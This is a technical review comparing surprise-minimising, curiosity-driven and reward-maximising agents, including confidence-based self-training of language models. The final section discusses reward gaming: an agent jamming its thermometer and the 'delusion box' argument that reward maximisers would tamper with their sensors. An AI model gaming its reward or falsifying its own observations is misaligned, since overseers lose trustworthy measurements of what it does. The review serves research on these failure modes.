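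On twelve simulated robot tasks with twelve runs each, the mixture scored 6% higher on average than the best earlier method, which only sought surprise. This average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Much of the gain came from a four-legged robot, whose walking score rose from 460 to 635. A two-legged robot's running score hardly changed, at 531 compared with 535. In two Doom games with plenty of disorder, the mixture also scored higher than a version that only avoided surprise, with 510 compared with 462 in one game and 63,497 compared with 51,793 in the other. When the researchers used one set of skills for both drives, performance fell sharply.

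The switch happens at half-time whatever the situation, so the butler robot would still be seeking surprise if the fire broke out in the morning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tried a more sophisticated switch, which worked better but needed tuning and extra computation.

An agent can also avoid surprise in one quantity while seeking it in another. Rhinehart and colleagues tested one reward that added information gain to the familiarity of the agent's beliefs about unseen parts of its world. In a room with a bouncing box, an agent with this reward tended to trap the box against a wall, so that it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. The researchers suspect that the agent let the box keep moving because the movement still provided information. Their main reward, which has no separate term for information gain, led the agent to freeze the box.

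### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Recent work on the noisy television problem mostly keeps the drive to explore, but rewards the agent for improving its predictions instead of for surprise itself. Random noise then brings no reward, because the agent cannot get better at predicting it.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) found in *Curiosity-Critic* that this is harder than it sounds. They tested agents in a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while squares in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half.

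| What the agent's reward measured | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Drop in error after one training update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |

A model that had learned nothing and gave every pixel an even chance would have an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5=7.07$, so the agent that sought prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. It spent its time in the random half instead. The simplest measure of progress did much better, but still worse than wandering at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a single before-and-after comparison. Another problem is that an update on a random pattern lowers the error for that pattern, which counts as progress even though the agent will never see the pattern again.

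Their solution is a second network that learns to predict how much error will remain at each square once the model has finished learning. The agent's reward is only the error above that amount. The remaining error should be easier to learn than the patterns themselves, and the estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true value after about 400 steps. But random movement is an unusually strong baseline in a grid without walls, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method in anything more complex.

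*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) also uses a second network, but this one estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current model's error, on a logarithmic scale. The researchers tested the method in a version of MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings.

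| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress performed best when there was noise but fairly poorly when there was none. It also did well in a three-dimensional maze, where it explored the largest area in both noisy versions and came a close second to another method in the version without noise. A designer who knows the environment has no noise may therefore do better with an older method.

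An agent's own movements can produce noise, just as a television can. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) studied agents that could see only what was in front of them in a chain of rooms. Turning round reveals things that the agent couldn't have predicted from its previous view, however long it trains, so turning works like changing the channel. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent more of its time turning as the chain got longer, and with six rooms it did hardly better than an agent with no curiosity.

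Blad and colleagues replaced that reward with a measure of how strongly each observation affects the parts of the model that recent observations have been steadily changing. Random observations push the model in inconsistent directions, so their effects cancel out over time. The agent still solved the six-room task with this reward. However, the measure doesn't distinguish useful learning from useless learning, which the researchers consider a limit of learning progress itself.

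These methods keep the agent from getting stuck watching the television, but they don't give it a reason to switch the television off. An agent that avoids surprise would have one if it couldn't leave the room. The two aims are compatible, and Furutanpey and Dustdar's combination of them did well in both the butterfly and maze environments.

### What to measure before choosing a drive

The easiest way to check which objective suits an environment is to estimate the entropy of the agent's observations under two policies, one that does nothing and one that acts at random. If doing nothing already gives an entropy near zero, avoiding surprise will probably teach the agent to do nothing. The random policy alone could be misleading, because an agent wandering around a static maze gets varied observations even though the maze never changes. Both runs should use the same sensors and probability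 model as the finished agent, since the entropy estimates depend on them.

Short training runs with each drive then show how far the agent can raise or lower entropy. The designer should keep the two figures separate, because adding them makes Gravitar and River Raid look alike. If seeking surprise seems promising, the designer should also check whether prediction errors shrink with practice in each part of the environment. Where they don't, the agent needs a reward for improving its predictions.

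The butterflies show that a designer also has to check how entropy relates to success. This takes a few examples of good and bad behaviour, which a person could produce by operating the robot by hand. Suppose random behaviour has an entropy of 100 nats, skilled behaviour has 60, and hiding in a corner has 5. An agent that avoids surprise will learn to hide, even though skilled behaviour has lower entropy than random behaviour. The designer would have to block off the corner, or change what the agent observes, until no easy failure has lower entropy than doing the job. If skilled and random behaviour have about the same entropy, as in Seaquest, neither drive can replace an explicit reward.

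## Training language models to be certain of their own answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one and repeating. Pretraining raises the probability the model gives to text that people have written, which lowers its surprise at that text. When developers later train the model on a reward, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to the pretrained version. Since 2025, researchers have also rewarded models for low surprise at their own answers, without telling them which answers are right. Counter-intuitively, this often makes the model more accurate at first, though with enough training it usually makes the model overconfident.

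### Surprise in ordinary training

Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the surprise of each next token in a large body of text. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/4 after "The capital of France is", the word has a surprise of 2 bits. Raising the probability to 1/2 lowers that to 1 bit. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can only lower surprise by predicting better. In the equation for average surprise, pretraining shrinks the KL divergence and leaves the entropy of the text unchanged. In active inference terms, this is perception without action. The dark room problem doesn't arise, because the model can't choose easier text.

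Training on a reward changes what the model writes. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the model during training and $r(y)$ the reward for a response $y$. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, recall, the best possible model is

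$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms puts surprise and reward in one formula:

$$-\ln\pi^*(y)=-\ln\pi_0(y)-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\ln Z.$$

This has the form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It is also KL matching, because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If the starting model gave every response the same probability, $\pi^*$ would be the softmax that turns utilities into prior preferences. KL matching favours lotteries, which is useful here because it keeps the model's responses varied.

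Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.2 and earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. Its probability rises to 0.65 with $\beta=0.5$ and reaches 0.9998 with $\beta=0.1$, though the reward still depends on an answer key.

### Replacing the answer key with confidence

Now let the reward be the log probability that the model itself gives to its answer, updated as the model changes. The average reward is then minus the entropy of the model's answers, and the objective becomes

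$$-(1-\beta)\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln\pi_0(y)].$$

If $\beta$ is below 1, both terms are highest when the model always gives the answer the starting model favoured. These experiments use a $\beta$ far below 1, typically 0.005, so the penalty only slows the approach to certainty.

Three questions with two options each show what this does to accuracy.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
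| Probability of the right answer | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Entropy of the answers (nats) | 0.67, 0.61, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.50 |
| Mean accuracy before training | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Mean accuracy at full certainty | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The entropies are the same in both sets because a 0.7 chance of being right is as uncertain as a 0.3 chance. The reward is therefore the same for both sets, though training helps with one and harms the other. It helps when the answers the model gives most often are mostly right. Even then, sampling many answers from the untrained model and taking the most common one would already score 0.67 on the first set.

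He and colleagues proved a similar result for majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each response that matches the most common answer. If the winning answer stays the same and training keeps raising its probability, the model converges on it, right or wrong. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using its average log probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

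The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for low entropy to be a useful signal. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and it must tend to be more confident when it is correct. Pretrained models often meet both conditions in mathematics, but not always. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) could not raise the near-zero accuracy of one Llama model that had only been pretrained, probably because it could not follow the chat format.

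### The first results

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as the only reward. The model did as well as or better than versions trained with 60,000 labelled examples. They also lowered a larger model's entropy without training it, by adjusting its output probabilities as it generated text. On a scientific programming benchmark, this larger model matched or beat GPT-4o and other commercial models from 2024.

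Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over all tokens to the model's prediction, averaged over the response. Negative entropy is, up to a constant, the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. Self-certainty still rewards the model for making unlikely tokens even less likely when doing so barely increases the entropy reward. If there were only two tokens and the model raised the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.99, negative entropy would rise by 0.27 nats and self-certainty by 1.10.

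They trained models on 7,500 competition maths problems and compared Intuitor with GRPO, a standard method that here rewarded correct answers.

| Model and test | Before | Intuitor | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, competition maths | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, school maths | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, writing programs | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, competition maths | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |

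The programming result is the most interesting, since neither method had trained on programs. Intuitor's models tended to explain their reasoning before writing code.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models to lower the average entropy of their next-token predictions, mostly using the test questions without the answers. A Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on a hard maths competition with 30 questions. On school maths, the only benchmark with separate training questions, the same model improved only from 90.6% to 91.1%, though a weaker Mistral model improved from 38.1% to 49.2%.

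*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes a method that lowers entropy over the meanings of answers instead of their wording, so that two phrasings of one answer count as agreement. The method raised a maths-trained Qwen model's score on maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

### How much of the gain is reasoning

Benchmarks often mark an answer wrong if it isn't in the required format, so a model can gain points without reasoning any better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated the two effects for Qwen2.5-3B on about 500 maths problems. After 20 updates with Intuitor's reward, answers that were both right and correctly formatted had gone up from 260 to 288. Right answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289, so nearly all the improvement was in the formatting. After 40 updates the total had dropped to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown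 shows that it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone, which raised Qwen2.5-7B from 11.0% to 15.6% on the hard competition, well short of 27.0%. Their models were instruction-tuned, so they had less to learn about format.

Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates why a small maths-trained Qwen model gained about 25 points on competition maths when training raised its entropy. If opposite objectives both help, a gain on that model is weak evidence for either. The test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this worry with a 7-billion-parameter model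 pretrained from scratch on text with such questions removed. Lowering entropy on one unlabelled example for about ten updates still produced substantial gains. So few updates on one example can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, which fits the view that this kind of training brings out what a model can already do.

### What happens when training continues

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell. With the self-certainty reward, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on competition maths, then fell to 45.4% by 80 updates. The instruction-tuned version got worse from the beginning, dropping from 63.6% to 49.6%. But the maths-trained model was still improving at 80 updates, and Qwen3-4B with an entropy reward had risen from 59.1% to 78.8%.

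These results are hard to reconcile with Intuitor's. Using the same reward and training questions, Zhao and colleagues report 61.2% for Qwen2.5-3B after 58 updates, while Zhang and colleagues report 49.6% after 60. Different settings could explain the gap, because Zhao and colleagues saw a larger model deteriorate until they cut its learning rate to a third.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". These words tend to come where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, so leaving them out lowers entropy. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 updates. At first this stops the model from rechecking a correct answer until it reaches its length limit. Later it also stops the model from detecting mistakes.

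He and colleagues ran longer tests with five confidence rewards on a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Nearly all their settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. How it failed depended on the reward:

| Reward | How the model fails |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Average entropy or average log probability | Repetitive text |
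| Self-certainty or majority vote | Slower decline in accuracy |

The models give short answers for the same reason that SMiRL agents end episodes early. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response 0.00003, so every extra token lowers the reward. Averaging over tokens removes the incentive to be brief but creates an incentive to add predictable text. If a model adds 90 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats each to a 10-token answer with 1 nat of entropy per token, the average falls to 0.11 nats. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push models towards formulaic text in creative writing, where there is no single right answer.

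None of this shows up in the reward. In two runs reported in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero. Stopping training at the best point therefore requires some questions with known answers, which the method was meant to do without. Another team, He and colleagues, suggests using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it predicted this well across seven models. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where the rewards almost never agree with the correct answers.

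Lu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They sort a response's tokens by certainty, divide the ranking into several bands, and compare it band by band with other responses to the same question. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of them, so a few extremely confident tokens are not enough. These are the average scores on 12 maths and science benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Intuitor, best checkpoint | Lu and colleagues, final checkpoint | Trained on correct answers |
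|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The comparison favours Intuitor, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint by accuracy on held-out problems. On the Llama model, though, simple majority voting scored 27.1%, higher than the new method. The gains are again much larger on the Qwen models.

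### Why more questions make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that more training data made models trained with majority voting less reliable, the reverse of its usual effect. Over 600 updates, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Most of the question sets Prabhudesai and colleagues used had 500 questions or fewer, which may be why they saw improvements in instruction-tuned models when Zhang and colleagues didn't.

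Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect with a simple model of yes-or-no questions. The learner samples three answers to a question and rewards those in the majority. If it says "yes" with probability $p$, the average push towards "yes" is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 1/2 and negative when it is below.

Suppose half the questions have a $p$ of 0.6 and half have 0.4. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel. If chance makes the learner slightly more likely to say "yes" to everything, raising the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039, which leaves a net push towards still more "yes" answers. If the learner starts out more confident, at 0.9 and 0.1, a small shift to 0.91 and 0.11 gives pushes of 0.067 and −0.076, and the net push undoes the shift. The net push changes from amplifying small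 shifts to undoing them at probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21.

The learner ends up saying "yes" to everything if its general inclination to say "yes" takes over before its opinions about individual questions are firm enough to resist. Every question strengthens the inclination, but an opinion about one question grows firmer only when that question comes up. In a larger training set each question comes up less often, which gives the inclination more time to take over. If it does, the sampled answers agree perfectly and accuracy falls to chance.

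Ding tested this on a small neural network that had to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version that could not favour one answer across all questions never collapsed, but it began to collapse when Ding restored that ability. A bonus for giving both answers equally often kept the ordinary network's answers balanced, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance. The theory explains the effect better than it predicts it. Predictions made from the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse.

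Another result shows that, in small-scale training, it matters little whether the model's answers to the training questions are correct. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of maths problems went up.

### How far the comparison with a surprise-avoiding agent goes

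The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) classifies confidence rewards as intrinsic motivation, and they closely resemble SMiRL. In both cases, the reference distribution follows the agent's own behaviour, but with a language model there is no lag, because the same probabilities generate the answer and score it. The model's average surprise therefore equals its entropy, as it eventually did for the heater controller with the learned reference.

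Reasoning can also work like the shelter in changeable weather, since a model may write a few uncertain tokens while it checks a step and then be sure of its answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens. But their reward averages over the whole response, so uncertain tokens written during checking lower it. If 10 tokens of checking have 1 nat of entropy each and 90 others have 0.1, the average is 0.19 nats. If the model skips the checking and every token has 0.1 nats, the average is 0.1.

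The comparison fails because, unlike in Tetris, the only unpredictability when a language model answers a maths question is in its own choice of tokens. In Berseth and colleagues' terms, this is a stable environment, where an agent can minimise surprise by standing still. The closest equivalent for a language model is writing repetitive text. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that exploration methods usually maximise entropy, whereas theirs improves reasoning by minimising it. This can work because the exploration already happened during pretraining.

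Some newer methods restore an external signal by rewarding a model for correctly predicting text that someone else wrote. He et al. consider such rewards more promising because they don't depend on what the model already believes. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong next word has a surprise of at least 4.6 nats when the right one appears. If it gives 0.99 to its own wrong answer, its average surprise is only 0.06 nats, which earns a high confidence reward.

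## Surprise minimisation and explicit reward compared

An agent that minimises surprise and one that maximises an explicit reward can behave identically, but this is guaranteed only under strict conditions. Outside those conditions, the few direct experiments mostly compare how much the designers built into each agent. The two approaches differ more clearly in what the designer must specify and in how an agent can score well without doing the intended task.

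### When both lead to the same behaviour

*What is value* shows how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of control theory. The replacement is exact for an agent that minimises only expected surprise. Active inference agents minimise expected free energy, which has extra terms, so the replacement is exact for them only under further conditions.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves what those conditions are. The environment has finitely many states, and the task has finitely many steps. The agent already knows the reward function and how likely each action is to lead to each state. Its preferences are the softmax of $\beta$ times the reward, where $\beta$ is a number. If the agent can see the state directly, minimising the expected free energy $G$ is KL matching, so the agent maximises the entropy of future states plus $\beta$ times the expected reward.

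As $\beta$ grows without limit, the reward outweighs the entropy, and the agent breaks ties in expected reward by picking the plan with the most varied future. For this to hold when the state is hidden, the agent's inferences about it must also be exact.

The result also depends on how the agent plans. The standard scheme gives each fixed sequence of actions a weight of $e^{-G}$, sums the weights of the sequences that begin with the same action, and picks the action with the largest total. This maximises reward one step ahead but not further. Sophisticated inference, a recursive scheme, starts from the last step, works out the best action in every state the agent might be in, and moves back one step at a time. In the limit of large $\beta$, it coincides with backward induction, a standard method for finding reward-maximising policies, and maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

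A choice between two doors shows how the standard and recursive schemes differ. The left door leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. In either room, pressing the button that matches the walls earns 1 and pressing the other earns nothing. Behind the right door, both buttons earn 0.8. Going left is worth 1, because the agent can look at the walls before it presses a button. But the standard scheme evaluates fixed action sequences, which specify the button in advance. "Left, then red" is therefore worth only 0.5, and the agent goes right when $\beta$ is large. The entropy term favours the left door by 0.69 nats, which corrects this mistake only when $\beta$ is below 2.3. Under the recursive scheme, the agent goes left at any $\beta$.

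Few practical agents meet all these conditions. Most have to learn how their environment works, and the published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates the agent's beliefs to save computation. With a moderate $\beta$, the agent also regains its preference for lotteries.

Reinforcement-learning researchers reached similar mathematics starting from reward. Their method, control as inference, works back from the desired outcome to the actions, as planning as inference does. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats active inference as one form of this method, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the two closely related. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control in a partly hidden environment and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference.

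Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the main difference between the two frameworks to how value enters the model. Control as inference keeps preferences out of the world model and adds a separate variable for success, which is more probable when the reward is high. Active inference builds preferences into the model itself, so a preferred observation is one that has a high probability under the model. Because control as inference keeps forecasts separate from goals, it avoids confusing expecting an outcome with wanting it.

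Even an agent whose only aim is to get certain observations may do better without minimising free energy. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) considers an agent that has to keep its observations near desired values, as a body does with its temperature. The usual method, minimising free energy, maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the desired observations. Moreno-Bote shows that maximising the log probability directly suits the problem better and gives a better solution.

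Maximising a bound can lead an agent to choose a plan that is less likely to produce the desired observation. For example, one plan might always give that observation a probability of 0.3, while another gives it 0.9 or 0.05 with even odds, for an overall probability of 0.475. A bound that averages the log probabilities is −1.20 for the first plan and −1.55 for the second, so an agent that maximised it would choose the first.

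### What the experiments compared

In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach a spot on a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back away and use the run-up to climb. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved the problem by specifying a distribution of desired states instead of a reward. The agent learned to expect the right movements before it could act. They describe the result as a proof of concept that reproduces the policies of reinforcement learning.

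The mountain-car experiment shows that expectations can drive skilled movement, but the agent didn't have to discover the solution, because its training contained it. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded only at the target has to find out for itself that driving away from the target helps. An agent that learns by imitation would be a fairer comparison.

The same paper shows that the method works even when the agent's expectations are arbitrary. One agent's model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. Its surroundings would have brought it to rest, but its expectations were so precise (a standard deviation of 0.00034) that it moved itself along the path and hardly deviated when an outside force pushed it. A later treatment of the mountain car, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, gave the agent a cost function, and the car then found its goal almost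 immediately. The agent didn't have to learn the long-term value of each state, but its design once again included an explicit score.

*Active inference* contains a more direct comparison. Sajid and colleagues used a three-by-three frozen lake with a Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole on the other. An agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee within 15 moves and nothing if it fell into the hole. They compared active inference with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, and with a Bayesian reinforcement learner, which keeps probabilities for where moves lead and where rewards are. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. The Frisbee stayed in place in one version and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

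| Agent | Average score, fixed Frisbee | Average score, swapping Frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves fading to zero | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent leads in the second column with a score of 98.9. An agent would get this score if it had an even chance of failing in the first episode and then failed once after each swap, for an expected 5.5 failures in 500 episodes. The other learners took around 40 episodes to recover from the first swap.

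The active inference agent adapted faster because the researchers gave it a model with two possible layouts, so it could infer from one fall into the hole that the layout had changed. The Bayesian learner's model did not include layouts, so it could only add each new result to its running counts. After 100 episodes with the Frisbee on one square, such a learner needs about as many contrary results before the counts balance. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might do just as well. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of building in the possibility that the goal can move, which a designer could do for either kind of agent.

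A second experiment on the fixed lake supports this reading. The researchers converted several reward functions into prior preferences, trained 100 agents of each kind and compared their average scores.

| Reward for Frisbee, hole | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, −100 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 100, 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 0, −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
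| 0, 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

With the same goals and similar models, the last two agents behaved almost identically. When the only goal was to avoid the hole, all three agents avoided both the hole and the Frisbee and walked about until time ran out. With no goal, the Q-learning agent went round in circles, while the other two still reached the Frisbee in over a third of episodes, so exploration without a reward is not unique to active inference.

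Sajid and colleagues mention a study in which active inference agents beat "reward-maximising" agents at Doom. The "reward-maximising" agents were also active inference agents, but without the information term, so the study tested the effect of that term and did not compare active inference with reinforcement learning.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent that learns games from their pixels. The agent divides each frame into objects, learns typical motions such as falling and bouncing, and learns how objects affect one another. The paper also introduces a benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which allows an agent only 10,000 interactions with each game. The agent learns how objects interact partly from the rewards it receives. Any success on the benchmark is therefore evidence for building knowledge about objects into a model, but not evidence that an agent could learn the games without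 a reward.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tests what happens when the designer specifies as little as possible. An agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight moves apart. Every step uses one unit of energy, a full food source restores 15, and the agent dies at zero. At each step, a full source has a 0.2 chance of emptying and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its signal about that source is equally likely to indicate full or empty.

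The active inference agent had no preferred location, and its only preference about energy was that zero energy be improbable. Yet it settled beside one food source and mostly stayed there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that this place minimises both risk and ambiguity. Away from food, the agent's sensors give two random signals, which together have an ambiguity of 1.39 nats. On a food source, one of the signals becomes reliable and the ambiguity drops to 0.69 nats. The agent gets this reduction at every step it spends there, whether or not it is hungry.

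The researchers compared the active inference agent with one that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Dying would end that variety, so this agent also looks for food. When the two survived for similar lengths of time, the maximum occupancy agent switched between food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The researchers could make the active inference agent roam by making its choices more random, but it then died sooner. At the least random setting, it lived longest and its location had an entropy of 0.7 nats, equivalent to dividing its time evenly between two squares. At the most random setting, the entropy was 2.7 nats, equivalent to about 15 squares.

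This comparison didn't include an agent with an explicit reward, and staying near food is a fault only if the designer wants the agent to travel. Still, the comparison shows that an agent with neutral preferences can favour one behaviour. The designers gave the agent no preference for staying in one corner, but its sensors and planning score together led it to stay there.

### What the designer has to specify

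Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of writing a reward function. For example, they ask whether an agent that controls a thermostat should get a reward for turning on the heating only in winter. An active inference agent can instead learn its preferences from experience. But on the frozen lake, some of their agents learned to prefer the hole. The researchers count such an agent as successful because it behaves consistently, although someone who wanted the Frisbee would not.

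Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that a separate preference distribution is "not a deep feature of active inference". The agent can instead score what happens with its ordinary predictive model, averaged over its possible actions. The designer then doesn't have to write preferences, but an agent that habitually stays in the dark room gets stuck there, because it gives high scores to what it already expects.

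Torresan and colleagues note that larger active inference systems commonly treat the task's reward as a preferred observation. The designer of such a system still writes the reward function, and must also decide how strongly the agent should expect to receive the reward.

The main choices are different for a reward function, a reference distribution fixed in advance and one the agent learns.

| Choice | Explicit reward | Fixed reference | Learned reference |
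|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are good | A number for each outcome | A probability for each outcome | No direct statement; depends on observations and early experience |
| How strong preferences are | Only relative sizes matter | Absolute strength matters if the agent also values entropy or information | Depends on the form of the probability model |
| What the agent observes | Can omit what the reward measures | Must distinguish good outcomes from bad | Determines what the agent tries to keep steady |
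| How far ahead it plans | Enough steps to reach the reward | Enough steps to recover from early surprises | Enough steps for a new state to become familiar |

Probabilities are an awkward way to express strong preferences. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants it to keep its battery charged and deliver parcels, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to being charged and 0.9 to having delivered. A flat battery then adds $\ln(0.99/0.01)=4.60$ nats of surprise compared with a charged one, and a missed delivery adds $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ nats compared with a completed one. If the robot minimises expected surprise, it will accept any delivery with less than a 48% risk of a flat battery. A designer who chose 0.99 to mean that the battery should "almost always" be charged would probably not expect this.

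To bring the acceptable risk down to 1%, the designer would have to give a flat battery a probability of about $10^{-95}$ or lower the preferred probability of delivery to 0.51. Neither number looks like a sensible expectation. With an explicit reward, the designer can write that a flat battery is as bad as 100 missed deliveries.

Surprise minimisation also takes away some of the designer's freedom in measuring success. A reward can depend on things the agent never observes. For example, a heater controller that has only a cheap thermometer could be rewarded during training according to the room's true temperature, measured with an expensive instrument. A reference distribution over observations can score only the cheap thermometer's readings. The designer could add the expensive instrument's readings to the observations, but they would again function as a reward.

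A reference distribution is convenient when examples are easier to produce than scores. The mountain-car agent learned from movements instead of a formula, and SMiRL's walking figure improved with recorded walks. Someone who can demonstrate a good gait may be unable to write down what score each joint angle should get. The designer still has to choose examples that cover the situations the agent will meet, and sensors that can detect what makes those examples good.

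Active inference also needs a model that can predict the consequences of plans. On the frozen lake, the two possible layouts in the model made much more difference than switching from rewards to preferences. On the grid with two food sources, the assumed reliability of the sensors affected where the agent lived. A reinforcement-learning agent that plans also needs a model, but that model affects behaviour only through forecasts of reward. In active inference, the model also determines how much the agent values information, so a mistake in the model can change what the agent pursues.

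### How an agent can game each objective

A misspecified reward lets an agent earn a high score by doing something the designer didn't want. The reward function may omit something, such as the electricity bill in the heater example, or it may depend on a sensor that the agent can interfere with. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, 2011) uses a hypothetical "delusion box", which lets an agent change its own observations, to study interference with sensors. The paper argues that ideal agents built to maximise reward, reach a goal or predict correctly would all use the box, but that an agent built to seek knowledge would not, because the box cuts it off from anything it could learn.

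To compare the incentives, suppose that when the heater controller heats the room without tampering, the thermometer reads "mild" 95% of the time and "cold" otherwise. The controller can also jam the thermometer so that its reading never changes. The fixed reference assigns a probability of 0.9 to "mild" and 0.05 to each of the other two readings. The learned reference has had time to match the readings.

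| What the controller tries to do | Honest heating | Jammed thermometer | Reading that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward (1 for "mild") | 0.95 | 1 | Mild |
| Minimise surprise, fixed reference | 0.36 bits | 0.15 bits | Mild |
| Minimise surprise, learned reference | 0.29 bits | 0 bits | Any |
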